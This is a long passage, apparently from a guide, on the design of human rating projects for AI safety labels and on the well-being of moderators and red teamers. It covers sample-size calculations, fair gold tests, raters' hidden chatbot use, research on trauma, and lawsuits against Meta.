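Suppose raters who see the neutral message flag 30% of replies, and the developer wants to know whether the moral message raises this to 35%. For the invented project, that would mean about 600 more flags among the 12,000 replies. The developer accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting a real one. The standard formula for the number of independent judgements in each group is:

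n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65] ÷ (0.35 − 0.30)² = 1,372

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much yes-or-no answers vary in the two groups. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many judgements.

Two raters could supply 1,372 judgements at 900 each, but the test would be very poor. If one rater were strict, their strictness would affect all 900 of their answers and look like an effect of the message. Judgements by the same rater are therefore not independent. Statisticians describe their similarity with a within-rater correlation, ρ, and multiply the required number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per rater.

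If ρ is 0.05 and each rater makes 900 judgements, the multiplier is 1 + 899 × 0.05, or 45.95. Each group then needs 1,372 × 45.95 ÷ 900, or about 70 raters. The invented project has only 40 raters, or 20 per group. Their 18,000 judgements per group provide as much information as about 392 independent ones, which gives the developer roughly a one in three chance of detecting the rise from 30% to 35%. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise, the message would have to raise the share to about 39.5%.

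Giving each rater fewer replies increases the number of raters needed surprisingly little:

| Judgements per rater | Raters per group | Rating time for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 199 | 66 hours |
| 50 | About 95 | 158 hours |
| 200 | About 75 | 500 hours |
| 900 | About 70 | 2,100 hours |

Collecting more judgements from each rater lets the developer estimate that rater's strictness more precisely, but doesn't help predict how strict the next rater would be. Even with unlimited judgements from each person, the test would need about 69 raters per group (1,372 × 0.05 = 68.6). Going from 50 judgements each to 900 reduces each group by about 25 raters but adds more than 1,900 hours of reading about violence and self-harm. The 50-judgement test is cheaper and much easier on the raters, even though the developer has to recruit and train more of them.

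Munir and colleagues found a p-value of 0.000039 for the increase in harm ratings when they treated all 1,040 ratings as independent, but 0.029 when they counted each participant once. They rightly treat the second figure as the main result. A developer who treated the ratings as independent could mistake the ratings of a few unusually strict people for strong evidence about a message.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, which the developer should replace with an estimate from a pilot. If the correlation is 0.10, a test with 50 judgements per rater needs about 162 raters per group instead of 95. These figures are for measuring the overall share of flags. The developer will measure misses and false alarms less precisely, because each depends on only some of the replies. The 50 replies can represent the project only if the developer draws them from the whole range, including plenty of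 borderline cases.

A developer with only 40 raters could measure how strict each person is before showing the moral message. Everyone would first judge 150 replies with the neutral message. Half would then read the moral message, and everyone would judge 150 more replies. With a correlation of 0.05, a rater's strictness in the first batch would account for about 79% of the differences between raters in the second. Adjusting for it would reduce the requirement to about 17 raters per group. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that raters do not change with practice or fatigue and that the message affects everyone alike, but 20 raters per group could still be enough.

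If the moral message makes raters stricter, the developer still has to decide whether that is an improvement. Catching ten more dangerous replies may justify ten more false alarms, or the added strictness may produce a chatbot that refuses to talk to people in distress. The safety lead should settle this in the written instructions, with borderline examples and a statement of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Raters can challenge a written standard, and the developer can apply it to people who join later and never see the original message.

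## Making it safe to report doubt, refuse or disagree

A right to challenge instructions does little for raters who expect the challenge to fail. The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet's worst content so AI can moderate* retells the story of Raina Singh, which The Guardian published in February 2026. Singh was 24 when she took a data annotation job in Bareilly, northern India, for about 35,000 rupees a month. For six months she mostly reviewed short messages and flagged scams. Then her employer moved her without notice to a project linked to an adult entertainment site, where she had to flag and remove child sexual abuse material. When she complained, her manager replied, "This is God's work – you're keeping children safe."

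Singh's complaint was that she had never imagined such material would be part of the job, and nobody had asked for her consent when the task changed. The manager could have returned her to the scam messages at the same pay or explained why that was impossible. Instead, the manager praised the work. The manager may have been right that it helped protect children, but the praise made the complaint harder to repeat, because anyone who objects a second time seems to put their own comfort ahead of a child's safety.

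Singh's employer later moved her and six colleagues to sorting pornography. When she raised concerns again, the answer was, "Your contract says data annotation – this is data annotation." This reply made no moral appeal but dismissed her complaint just as effectively, so the moral language may have mattered less than the employer's power to end the conversation. This is one former worker's testimony, and The Siasat Daily gives no response from the manager. Her account can't show how often managers answer this way or whether this one meant to silence her.

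### Why raters keep quiet

Some raters have little time for doubt. For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 social media moderators in India about how they reach decisions. The moderators routinely received around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), which leaves about 19 seconds per item if they take no breaks. The same researchers report in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025) that employers expected at least 95% accuracy.

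The researchers also watched moderators work over shared screens. One avoided "de-ranking" content (making it less visible) because that took four steps, while removing it took two. She skipped items flagged for de-ranking, so impersonations often stayed online until another moderator dealt with them. On some platforms, moderators instead took the shortcut of removing content they could have de-ranked.

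Over time, moderators reduced long guidelines to a short list of ethically unambiguous violations. A moderator who works from such a list rarely has reason to report doubt, because the list leaves out the doubtful cases. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common these habits are, and moderating live posts is different from rating a chatbot's replies. But many raters also work against a timer, which gives them the same reason to take shortcuts.

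Complaining also puts a rater's income at risk. One freelance moderator's work group received the message, "If you guys can't do the work and complete the targets, you may leave." Tania Chatterjee, who led the study, thinks moderators are unlikely to complain during an employment crisis, particularly new graduates who hope the job will lead to a better one. Monsumi Murmu, another moderator in The Siasat Daily's article, had four months left on her contract and said, "Finding another job worries me more than the work itself."

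The labour rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines. Some lost money when they missed targets they considered unrealistic, according to IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026) argues that algorithmic management, in which software assigns and monitors work, makes data workers' position more precarious. Mark Graham, director of the research group Fairwork, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that companies can move these jobs between countries very easily. A team that complains may reasonably fear that the client will give its work to a quieter team.

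Confidentiality agreements discourage raters from seeking help outside the company. When Renso Bajala, a former outsourcing worker in the Philippines, described his job to a journalist, his employer accused him of breaching his agreement, according to BehanBox, an Indian news outlet. Raters who have signed a broad agreement may not know whether it allows them to talk to a doctor or a union, so it is safest for them to say nothing.

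Even raters who are willing to complain may not know whom to approach. BehanBox gives the example of someone in Chittoor who works at an outsourcing centre, for a start-up in Hyderabad, on data for a company in London. The centre's supervisor can't change the London company's instructions, and that company may never hear of the objection.

### A gold test that punishes disagreement

Accuracy scores can suppress disagreement even when nobody intends it. Suppose the invented project tests each rater with 20 gold items and sets the pass mark at 85%, or 17 correct. Sixteen of the items have clear answers. Informed people disagree about the other four, but the test accepts only one answer for each.

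| Rater | Clear items right (of 16) | Contested items matching the preset answer (of 4) | Total score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, disagrees with the preset answers | 15.5 on average (97%) | 0 | 78% | Fails |
| Careful, agrees with the preset answers | 15.5 on average (97%) | 4 | 98% | Passes |
| Careless, agrees with the preset answers | 13 (81%) | 4 | 85% | Passes |

The first two raters are equally careful. The first would fail even after getting every clear item right, because 16 out of 20 is 80%. The third makes three plain mistakes and keeps the job.

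Raters who need the work therefore have a reason to give the preset answers even if they disagree with them. Suppose 2,400 of the project's 12,000 replies resemble the contested items, and 12 of the 40 raters disagree with the developer about them. If three randomly chosen raters label each reply, about 1,600 of the 2,400 should receive at least one dissenting label, but none will if all 12 raters start giving the expected answer.

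Scoring the clear items separately solves most of this problem. With the same 85% pass mark, a rater must get 14 of the 16 right. A rater who is right 97% of the time will pass about 99% of such tests, whatever they think about the contested items. But a rater who is right only 81% of the time will still pass about 39% of them, because 16 items are too few for a reliable result. Combining several batches into one score on 64 clear items would reduce that to about 20%.

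The developer also has to find out which items are contested. Its own staff may all share an opinion and mistake it for a fact. A mixed panel helps identify these items, as do the raters' answers. If a quarter of the raters who do well on other items reject the same preset answer, the safety lead should review that answer before anyone loses points for rejecting it.

Separate scoring does not require the developer to adopt every dissenting view. Privacy International's *Content moderators struggle with working conditions* summarises a 2023 report from Hyderabad, where managers sometimes told moderators to leave up content that the moderators would rather have removed, such as killings of animals. A company may have to apply one standard to everybody, but it can still record the moderator's original judgement next to the final decision. Whoever reviews the standard can then see how often moderators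 object to it.

### Letting raters skip, hesitate and explain

Paid skipping lets a rater refuse a single reply without leaving the project. It costs little in wages. If raters skip 4% of the 36,000 judgements after ten seconds each, the developer pays for four extra hours.

The greater burden falls on other raters. If ten of the 40 raters skip all of their roughly 45 graphic replies, the remaining 30 must judge about 60 each. Only people who can tolerate graphic replies will then label them, and their idea of what is dangerous may differ from that of the raters who skip. The developer should therefore track who skips which kind of material and cap how much of it any one rater receives.

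An "unsure" button helps raters who are willing to judge a reply but can't do so confidently. Without it, they have to guess, and a guess looks the same as a considered answer in the data. But raters under time pressure may use the button to avoid thinking, and a reply with one vote each for "dangerous", "safe" and "unsure" has no majority. It helps to have raters choose a reason from a short list. For example, a rater who lacks context can be shown more of the conversation, and one who finds an instruction unclear can be referred to the safety lead. If the reply could be judged either way, "unsure" may be the correct answer.

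Developers learn more from written explanations, but these take time to write. If only raters who disagree have to explain themselves, agreeing is easier. The developer could instead require a reason for a random 5% of judgements, whatever the label, and make reasons optional for the rest. At 30 seconds each, the 1,800 required reasons would take 15 hours.

Time targets can undo all these measures. A rater who has 19 seconds for each item will seldom take 30 seconds to explain a doubt. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* calls on technology companies to remove productivity targets for the most disturbing content and to have people oversee performance evaluations. These changes make work slower and output less predictable. In the invented project, the developer could keep using its estimate of a minute per reply for planning but stop using it to score individual raters.

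### Where a complaint can go

Some objections concern more than one reply, and raters may want to make them anonymously, but anonymous reporting works poorly in small teams. If a member of Singh's group of seven had reported the move to pornography, the manager could have guessed who it was from the wording or from earlier complaints. The developer could collect reports from several teams and show managers only a summary, though this would delay fixing urgent problems. If the recipient can also message the rater without learning who it is, they can ask for a missing fact instead of abandoning the report.

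A rater who loses points or access to work needs a way to appeal, which means giving their name. The reviewer should be someone who did not write the preset answer, and the rater should stay on the project at full pay until the reviewer decides. If each of the 40 raters appeals five judgements and each appeal takes six minutes, the reviewer will need 20 hours. When an appeal succeeds, the reviewer should also correct the scores of other raters who gave the same answer, because most people who lose a point will not appeal.

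Neither route helps if the complaint is about the people who run it. An outside contact could be a union, a regulator or an independent ombudsperson whom the vendor can't dismiss. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* reports that the Data Labelers' Association in Kenya is organising workers to demand an end to "draconian" confidentiality agreements. GIZ notes that rules on algorithmic management are still at an early stage in the Global South, so a regulator there may have little power to act.

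An outside contact can learn confidential information and can't change the instructions. The developer should therefore list in the confidentiality agreement whom raters may speak to and about what, and name the person at the developer who must respond. If the raters work for a vendor, that person should work for the company that wrote the instructions.

Managers also need a rule for replying to complaints. They should first say what will change and by when, or why nothing can change. A manager could have told Singh, "You can go back to the scam messages today at the same pay, and I will find out why nobody asked you." After answering the complaint, the manager could also mention that the work protects children.

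### Paying for honest minority answers

A developer could also change what it rewards. Paying raters who agree with the majority encourages them to guess what other people will say. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a scoring rule for questions that have no verifiable answer. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how other people will answer. The rule then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

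score for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions instead of adding them. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose all 40 raters judge one contested reply. Twelve (30%) call it dangerous and expect 35% of raters to agree. The other 28 call it safe and expect only 15% to call it dangerous. The geometric average of the predictions for "dangerous" is about 19.3%, so that answer scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.193), or about 0.44. "Safe" was chosen by 70% of raters against an average prediction of about 78.4%, so it scores about −0.11. The minority answer therefore scores higher.

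The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A rater who finds the reply dangerous will usually expect that view to be more common than the other raters expect it to be. To that rater, "dangerous" is therefore the answer most likely to turn out more common than the group predicted, so answering honestly has the highest expected score. This holds only if the other raters also answer honestly. The method also needs many answers to the same question, so the developer could use it on a small shared set of contested replies but not on replies with three raters each.

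The evidence for such schemes is mixed. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, compared a range of social and financial incentives on a content analysis task in an online labour market. Workers were more accurate when they were asked to think about how their peers would respond and also had a financial incentive. Most other incentives had weak effects. This supports asking raters for predictions, but an incentive that makes people more accurate on such a task won't necessarily make them readier to report an unpopular moral view.

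*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tested a related bonus scheme, the peer truth serum, against biases that workers share, which a majority vote can't remove. The largest reported gain in accuracy was 80%, which was not typical. But when researchers tried to repeat an earlier finding that Prelec's rule changes how people answer survey questions, people paid under the rule answered much like people paid just for finishing.

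A bonus can't make up for the fear of losing the job. Suppose a rater could earn $5 for honest answers and has ten hours of work left at $18 an hour. If honesty raises the risk of losing that $180 by more than about 3 percentage points, the rater is better off conforming. The developer should fix the gold test before spending money on a clever scoring rule.

### Raters who secretly use chatbots

A rater who submits a chatbot's judgement as their own is also not being candid with the developer, which paid for a human opinion and believes it has one. If the rater pastes private messages into the chatbot, its provider may receive them too.

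Hidden chatbot use also undermines the majority vote, which removes errors only if raters make them independently. If all three raters copy the same chatbot and it misses 10% of dangerous replies, the majority vote will miss the same 10%. The raters will agree perfectly, and the developer may take this as a sign of quality.

Nobody has a reliable current figure for how many AI raters use chatbots to do their work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), which tests ways to detect and reduce chatbot use among survey respondents, cites two papers about crowdworkers. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers in its study used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* put the figure at around 30% for a summarising task. Asking workers not to use a model and making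 it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. These figures are old and come from summarising, an obvious job for a chatbot, so they are a poor guide to how many people use one for a judgement that takes a single click. Such a judgement also leaves no text for a detector to examine.

Some raters use a chatbot to meet a speed target or avoid reading something horrible, and others because they are writing in a second language. Schirra, Volkov and Bentley (2025) took the title of their paper on research participants from a description of chatbots as "something to polish your own thoughts, rather than create thoughts for you". A rater who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of an explanation still makes the judgement, but one who asks it whether the reply being rated is dangerous lets the chatbot make it.

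Detection software could make matters worse. Suppose 12 of the 40 raters use a chatbot, and a detector flags 80% of them along with 10% of the other 28. It would flag about 12 people, about three of them innocent. Raters who fear a false accusation may write less, or make their explanations clumsier to seem human.

A better policy is to say which uses of chatbots are allowed and let raters declare any others without losing pay for the item. The developer can then set aside the judgements that came from a model. It should penalise only raters who knowingly conceal a banned use, and let them appeal. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect data from people, asked when chatbot use by crowdworkers is acceptable and which detection tools respondents had found reliable. It also asked whether respondents had used generative AI to fill in the survey. A developer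 could ask its raters the same question about their work, provided that they don't lose the work for truthfully answering yes.

### Telling refusal from shirking

Some raters will misuse the freedom to skip. In the experiment on charitable messages, workers falsely called readable text illegible to avoid transcribing it. In the invented project, two raters might each skip 40 of their 900 replies for very different reasons:

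| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic replies skipped (of 45) | 36 | 2 |
| Other replies skipped (of 855) | 4 | 38 |
| Clear gold items right | 97% | 84% |

Rater A avoids one kind of material and works carefully on the rest, which suggests an objection or distress. Rater B skips about 4% of both graphic and ordinary replies and makes many plain mistakes. That looks more like shirking, especially if the skipped replies are mostly long ones. But B may be exhausted or struggling with the whole task, so the figures justify talking to B rather than dismissing them.

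When a rater objects to a task, managers should offer different work of the same length, difficulty and pay rather than try to judge how sincere the objection is. A rater may refuse on religious grounds, because of a bad memory or for a reason they can't explain, and an articulate person who wants to avoid work can easily invent a principle. The offer is a better test because someone who objects to the material will usually accept the other work and do it well, while someone avoiding effort gains nothing by switching. The developer needs enough milder work to offer, and a small vendor may not have it.

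A rater can object to the project's purpose, and therefore to rating any of the replies. Suppose a rater learns that the labels will also help a company monitor schoolchildren's messages, and refuses to continue. The rater's pattern of skipped replies would not reveal this objection, and switching to milder replies for the same client would not resolve it. The developer should pay for the hours worked, offer a different project if it has one, and record the reason in the rater's own words. If eight of the 40 raters give the same reason, the person who approved the new use should respond to it before the vendor looks for replacements.

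## Keeping raters well over months, and letting them leave

A rater who copes with 15 hours of chatbot replies about self-harm may not cope with half a year of them. Suppose the developer keeps all 40 raters on the invented project for another 26 weeks to check new versions of the chatbot, at 20 hours a week and $18 an hour. At a minute per reply, each rater reads about 31,000 more replies, including about 1,560 graphic ones if the share stays at the original sample's 5%.

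### Four kinds of harm

Exposure to other people's suffering can give raters secondary trauma, with symptoms such as nightmares, constant alertness or images from work that come back at home. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, explain that American psychiatry's diagnostic manual allows a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) after exposure through a screen only if the exposure is part of the person's job.

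Burnout is the exhaustion and cynicism that build up when a job keeps demanding more than a worker can give. It can affect even raters who see nothing upsetting, such as those who only draw boxes around pedestrians. Numbing is a weakening of emotional reactions to material that used to upset the rater. It may make the work bearable, but it may also persist outside work or make dangerous material look ordinary. Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame about having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that the person believes is wrong.

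A rater can have all of these problems at once, but they need different remedies. A holiday may relieve burnout without easing guilt. Blurring a picture makes it less vivid but doesn't help a red teamer who is ashamed of writing the request that produced it. A manager who asks only whether raters feel stressed won't know which remedy to offer.

### How common the harm is

Most of the evidence concerns social media moderators. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) has the sample least distorted by self-selection. Of the roughly 200 moderators at an international entertainment company, 160 took part, so the results can't come only from the most aggrieved. On a ten-question measure of distress over the past week, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, compared with 17.2% of students in an earlier study. Students are a poor comparison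 group, though, because the moderators mostly live in Asia and are about 30 on average. Only 29% of the moderators saw distressing material every day, so the survey may understate the harm in harsher jobs.

Gauthier and colleagues measured specific illnesses. They surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors, with a focus on India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support and did not expect to see distressing material.

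| Measure | 166 international moderators | 19 US moderators | 26 US labellers and support workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD (questionnaire) | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| PTSD (clinical interview) | No interviews | 5.3% (one person) | 0% |
| Probable depression (questionnaire) | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

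Gauthier and colleagues also write that about half the international sample (47.8%) probably had PTSD. That percentage is 43 of the 90 people who reported a qualifying trauma. Those 43 people are 25.9% of the full sample of 166.

Five of the 19 US moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but trained interviewers diagnosed it in only one. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate rather than a diagnosis. The interviews don't show that PTSD is rare, though, because one case among 19 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 26%.

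The comparison with data labellers is not clear-cut. In the interviews, moderators' PTSD symptoms were 1.5 standard deviations more severe. But interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, and apparently only one of the 26 labellers had one, so the other 25 counted as zero. On the questionnaire, the two groups did not differ reliably. Moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but six cases among moderators and one among labellers would be enough to produce that ratio.

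Surveys of current workers miss those who have already left. Suppose 100 raters start, 30 become ill and 20 of those 30 quit. A survey of the remaining 80 would find 10 ill people, or 12.5% instead of 30%.

Studies that rely on volunteers can instead overstate distress, because people whom the job has hurt may be keener to respond. Spence and DeMarco report that 34.6% of moderators in their earlier anonymous online research had moderate-to-severe distress. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues give 93.1% in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) for what appears to be the same research, perhaps because they also count mild distress. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes from the people who collected the data.

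Litigants are an even more selective group. Even if all of the roughly 185 moderators suing Meta in Kenya had PTSD, we could not infer how many of their former colleagues do. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a single case from a Barcelona hospital, which shows that PTSD can follow this work but not how often it does.

### Red teamers have to write the harm

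In summer 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 moderators, data labellers and red teamers and interviewed 22 for *AURA* (2024). Nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming. One worker had to read white supremacist blogs closely enough to learn how the bloggers use language. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red teaming, the worse they could feel about having made a model produce something harmful.

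Another red teamer sent the model prompts from a prepared list and found it reassuring to think, "I didn't come up with this." The list protected this tester by making the attack feel less like their own doing, an effect similar to Bandura's displacement of responsibility. A developer may reasonably accept that effect to spare testers guilt, but a fixed list will miss attacks that only a particular tester would think of.

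Zhang and colleagues then presented their findings to 14 people in workshops. Moral injury was among the problems participants were least inclined to recognise. But only one participant identified as an AI tester, so the workshops provide little evidence about moral injury among red teamers.

Pendse and colleagues argue that red teaming carries a distinct risk because testers take part in creating the harm. They present no new data in their position paper and draw on evidence from other activities. Veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for exposure to violence. Some actors have had trouble separating themselves from traumatic roles. The closest parallel is a virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress while giving shocks to a learner they knew was not real. Participants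 who communicated with the learner only by text also became stressed, though less so.

These examples make harm to red teamers plausible but don't show how common it is. Pendse and colleagues go further by attributing nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of PTSD to red teamers, based partly on *AURA*. Zhang and colleagues diagnosed nobody in that study, and their survey respondents as a whole reported that nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare.

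The same paper proposes several protections:

- Testers use a separate username or computer profile for attacks, to mark the end of the role. Actors call this de-roling.
- After a session, they discuss with one another how it felt to succeed as well as how they did it.
- Managers vary the subjects that each tester works on.
- Developers pay current and former content workers to support their peers.

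These measures are cheap and sensible, but Pendse and colleagues did not test them on red teamers.

Anthropic asked participants about their well-being in its 2022 study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, and Pendse and colleagues report that they felt positive about the task. But most participants in the Korean study of *jibangdae* stereotypes were willing to repeat a task that had distressed them, so the positive answers from 2022 can't rule out harm, especially over months.

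### Limiting exposure

Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 8.4). Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored barely higher than those who saw it less often. In *AURA*, people who worked more hours without a break from such content tended to sleep worse (correlation 0.43).

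Gauthier and colleagues found no clear relationship between daily hours of exposure to distressing content and either PTSD or depression. They conclude that how the work is organised matters, not just the amount of exposure. But their statistical model also adjusted for intrusive memories and how upsetting these were. If exposure harms people by causing such memories, adjusting for them would hide part of its effect.

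On this evidence, a developer should limit how many days include graphic material and how long each session lasts. Each rater on the extended project would see about 60 graphic replies a week, which the developer could put into two half-hour sessions on different days instead of scattering them across every shift. Raters might judge a reply differently when everything around it is graphic, so the developer should mix in ordinary replies and check whether the labels change. This arrangement suits people who already know the work, but newcomers still need to see an unsorted batch early so they can decide whether to stay.

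### Blurring, breaks and automated filters

Zhang and colleagues asked workers to rate how useful they found protective tools. Controls for video and audio speed scored highest, at 4.1 out of 5. People with longer unbroken exposure tended to find blurring and blocked-out faces more useful. The survey did not measure the tools' effects on distress or accuracy.

A tool that hides detail may also hide the reason for a decision. One interviewee needed a black-and-white filter, while another looked at images unfiltered to understand their context. In the survey, 24 of the 67 workers could turn off the video but never did. Raters should therefore control these tools themselves.

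Greyscale can't soften text, but the developer can hide a graphic passage until the rater chooses to open it. The developer could test whether this affects accuracy by hiding such passages for a random half of the raters and comparing how many dangerous replies each half misses.

The evidence on rotation and breaks is mostly indirect. Spence and DeMarco recommend both and cite supporting research, but did not test either. In *AURA*, one worker's employer measured productivity by time spent viewing content, which caused trouble on days when there was too little to review. A workshop participant said that attending career events would cut into assigned production hours. Many raters won't take breaks that count against their targets.

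Automated filtering reduces the number of replies people must judge, but may leave them with a higher proportion of graphic ones. Of the 12,000 replies in the original project, about 600 are graphic. Suppose a filter correctly settles 9,000 ordinary replies and 300 graphic ones. People then judge the remaining 2,700, of which 11% are graphic instead of 5%. If the developer shortens raters' hours, they see half as many graphic replies in total. If it fills the spare time with more replies that the filter couldn't settle, each rater sees nearly seven graphic replies an hour instead of three. Pendse and colleagues fear something similar in red teaming, where people may have to produce the disturbing content that automated attacks overlook.

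### Colleagues and counsellors

In the international sample, moderators who had discussed their job with more people had less severe depression and, among those with a qualifying trauma, less severe PTSD. Pendse and colleagues cite an earlier finding that moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed. These are correlations, and people may talk less because they are ill. Still, they are a reason to let raters talk about how the job affects them.

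Support from colleagues can help, but it has limits. One worker in *AURA* valued group therapy because others had similar experiences. Another kept seeing upsetting material on colleagues' screens and worried about passing the distress on to family at home. A peer group can avoid some of this distress by discussing reactions without describing the material.

The evidence for counselling is more mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the well-being service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but not significantly less general distress. Distressed people are more likely to seek help, which could make a useful service look ineffective. Most respondents (61%) said the service made them feel valued or heard.

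About 31% were at least somewhat worried about confidentiality, and these people had more distress and secondary trauma. Again, their symptoms may explain the worry. But some raters won't speak openly to a counsellor who might report to their manager, so the counsellor should work for an outside practice and send the developer invoices without names.

Raters can't always use the support they are offered. All 67 respondents in *AURA* reported access to professional support, but only 48 had used it, including five of the nine red teamers. One interviewee said the sessions at their workplace were "not for vendors". Another found their sessions a waste because the rules excluded problems outside work. A developer that wants contractors to use counselling should pay them for the time and let them choose what to talk about.

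### Whether numbing makes raters miss danger

One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees thought that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud a worker's judgement. Another felt both hardened and hypersensitive. These accounts are a reason to test whether raters' judgement suffers, but the study did not measure anyone's accuracy over time.

Numbing could make raters more lenient because a reply that alarmed them in the first week now looks ordinary. It could also help them stay calm and read more carefully. The developer can find out by mixing the same kind of test replies into the work at the beginning and after four months. Suppose a rater's results, out of 100 dangerous and 100 safe replies each time, are these:

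| | Dangerous replies missed | Safe replies flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 20 | 10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Fourth month | 30 | 5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |

The rater still distinguishes dangerous replies from safe ones about as well as before, but now needs a reply to look more dangerous before flagging it. Exhaustion would be more likely to lower d′, the measure of how well the rater tells the two apart. Numbness could raise the threshold for flagging, but so could practice or feedback from managers. The developer should give the same test to new raters with the same instructions and ask both groups how strongly they reacted to the replies.

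If experienced raters have become more lenient, moving them to other material for a few weeks and then repeating the test would show whether the change wears off. This is kinder than reminding them that lives are at stake, which might restore the old threshold but would also push them to feel distress they have learned to keep at a distance.

### Belief in the cause

A worker in *AURA* said the job was hard but could be rewarding because it kept vulnerable users safe. Others stayed motivated by learning how many children they had helped to save or how an investigation had progressed. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend showing workers the good their work has done, for example in a weekly newsletter. Pendse and colleagues go further and suggest that organisations present red teaming as "bearing witness" to harm on behalf of the people it might affect.

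Neither team tested whether such messages reduce distress. The messages might well ease moral injury, since a tester who sees that an attack led to a repair has reason to feel less guilty, but they are unlikely to stop nightmares. They could also make it harder to leave, because a rater who believes children depend on the work may feel that quitting means abandoning them. Zhang and colleagues called this kind of problem the "double-edged sword of heroism", but it was another of the ideas their workshop participants agreed with least.

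People who believe in the cause may also be healthier for other reasons, and those who become ill may stop believing in it. To separate these possibilities, the developer could send a monthly report of faults that raters found and engineers fixed to a random half of the raters, then offer all raters milder work at the same pay. If the reports lower distress and struggling raters still accept the offer, belief in the cause is probably protecting them. If the reports make struggling raters more likely to refuse the offer, belief is keeping them in work that harms them. Forty raters are too few to tell which is true, so the developer would need to combine results from several projects.

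Until someone runs such a test, the developer should report results without asking for sacrifice. For example, it could tell raters, "Engineers fixed 14 of the 20 faults you found," so that they can judge the value of the work for themselves. It should not say, "Children need you to keep going," because that amounts to telling raters to ignore their own limits.

### What courts and unions have achieved

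In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether Facebook was at fault. Spence and DeMarco also mention a Spanish court's ruling that a moderator's mental illness was due to the job.

The Kenyan cases concern who owes a duty to outsourced workers. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator at Sama, sued in 2022, and about 185 other moderators followed in 2023. Meta argued that it did not operate in Kenya or employ them directly. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal ruled that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. It refused, however, to make the companies keep paying them in the meantime (TRT World, *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*).

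The case has moved slowly since then. The labour court postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry* (2026). It later ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. That order was a procedural step, though the headline of allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators* suggests a victory. The case was back in court on 19 October 2026, and Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) stresses that the claims have not yet been established. In November, the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing, as Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

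Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that moderators described insufficient access to counsellors, while Sama has said it offered unlimited mental health support. Both could be true if Sama employed counsellors but moderators' schedules left little time to see them. The court will have to establish what happened.

More than four years after the first suit, one petitioner told allAfrica that the moderators were receiving no mental health care and that most were getting worse. Compensation may eventually help them, but it comes too late to serve as treatment. In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni reports a further suit against Meta and Sama. Those claims may take just as long to resolve.

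Workers can also lose their jobs while pursuing legal action. In 2025, a Telus subsidiary in Barcelona laid off 2,062 people after its moderation contract with Meta ended. The main unions accepted the layoff package, but a smaller one, FIST, asked a court in September 2026 to cancel the layoffs, alleging retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of the workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination. Telus attributed the layoffs to the end of the contract.

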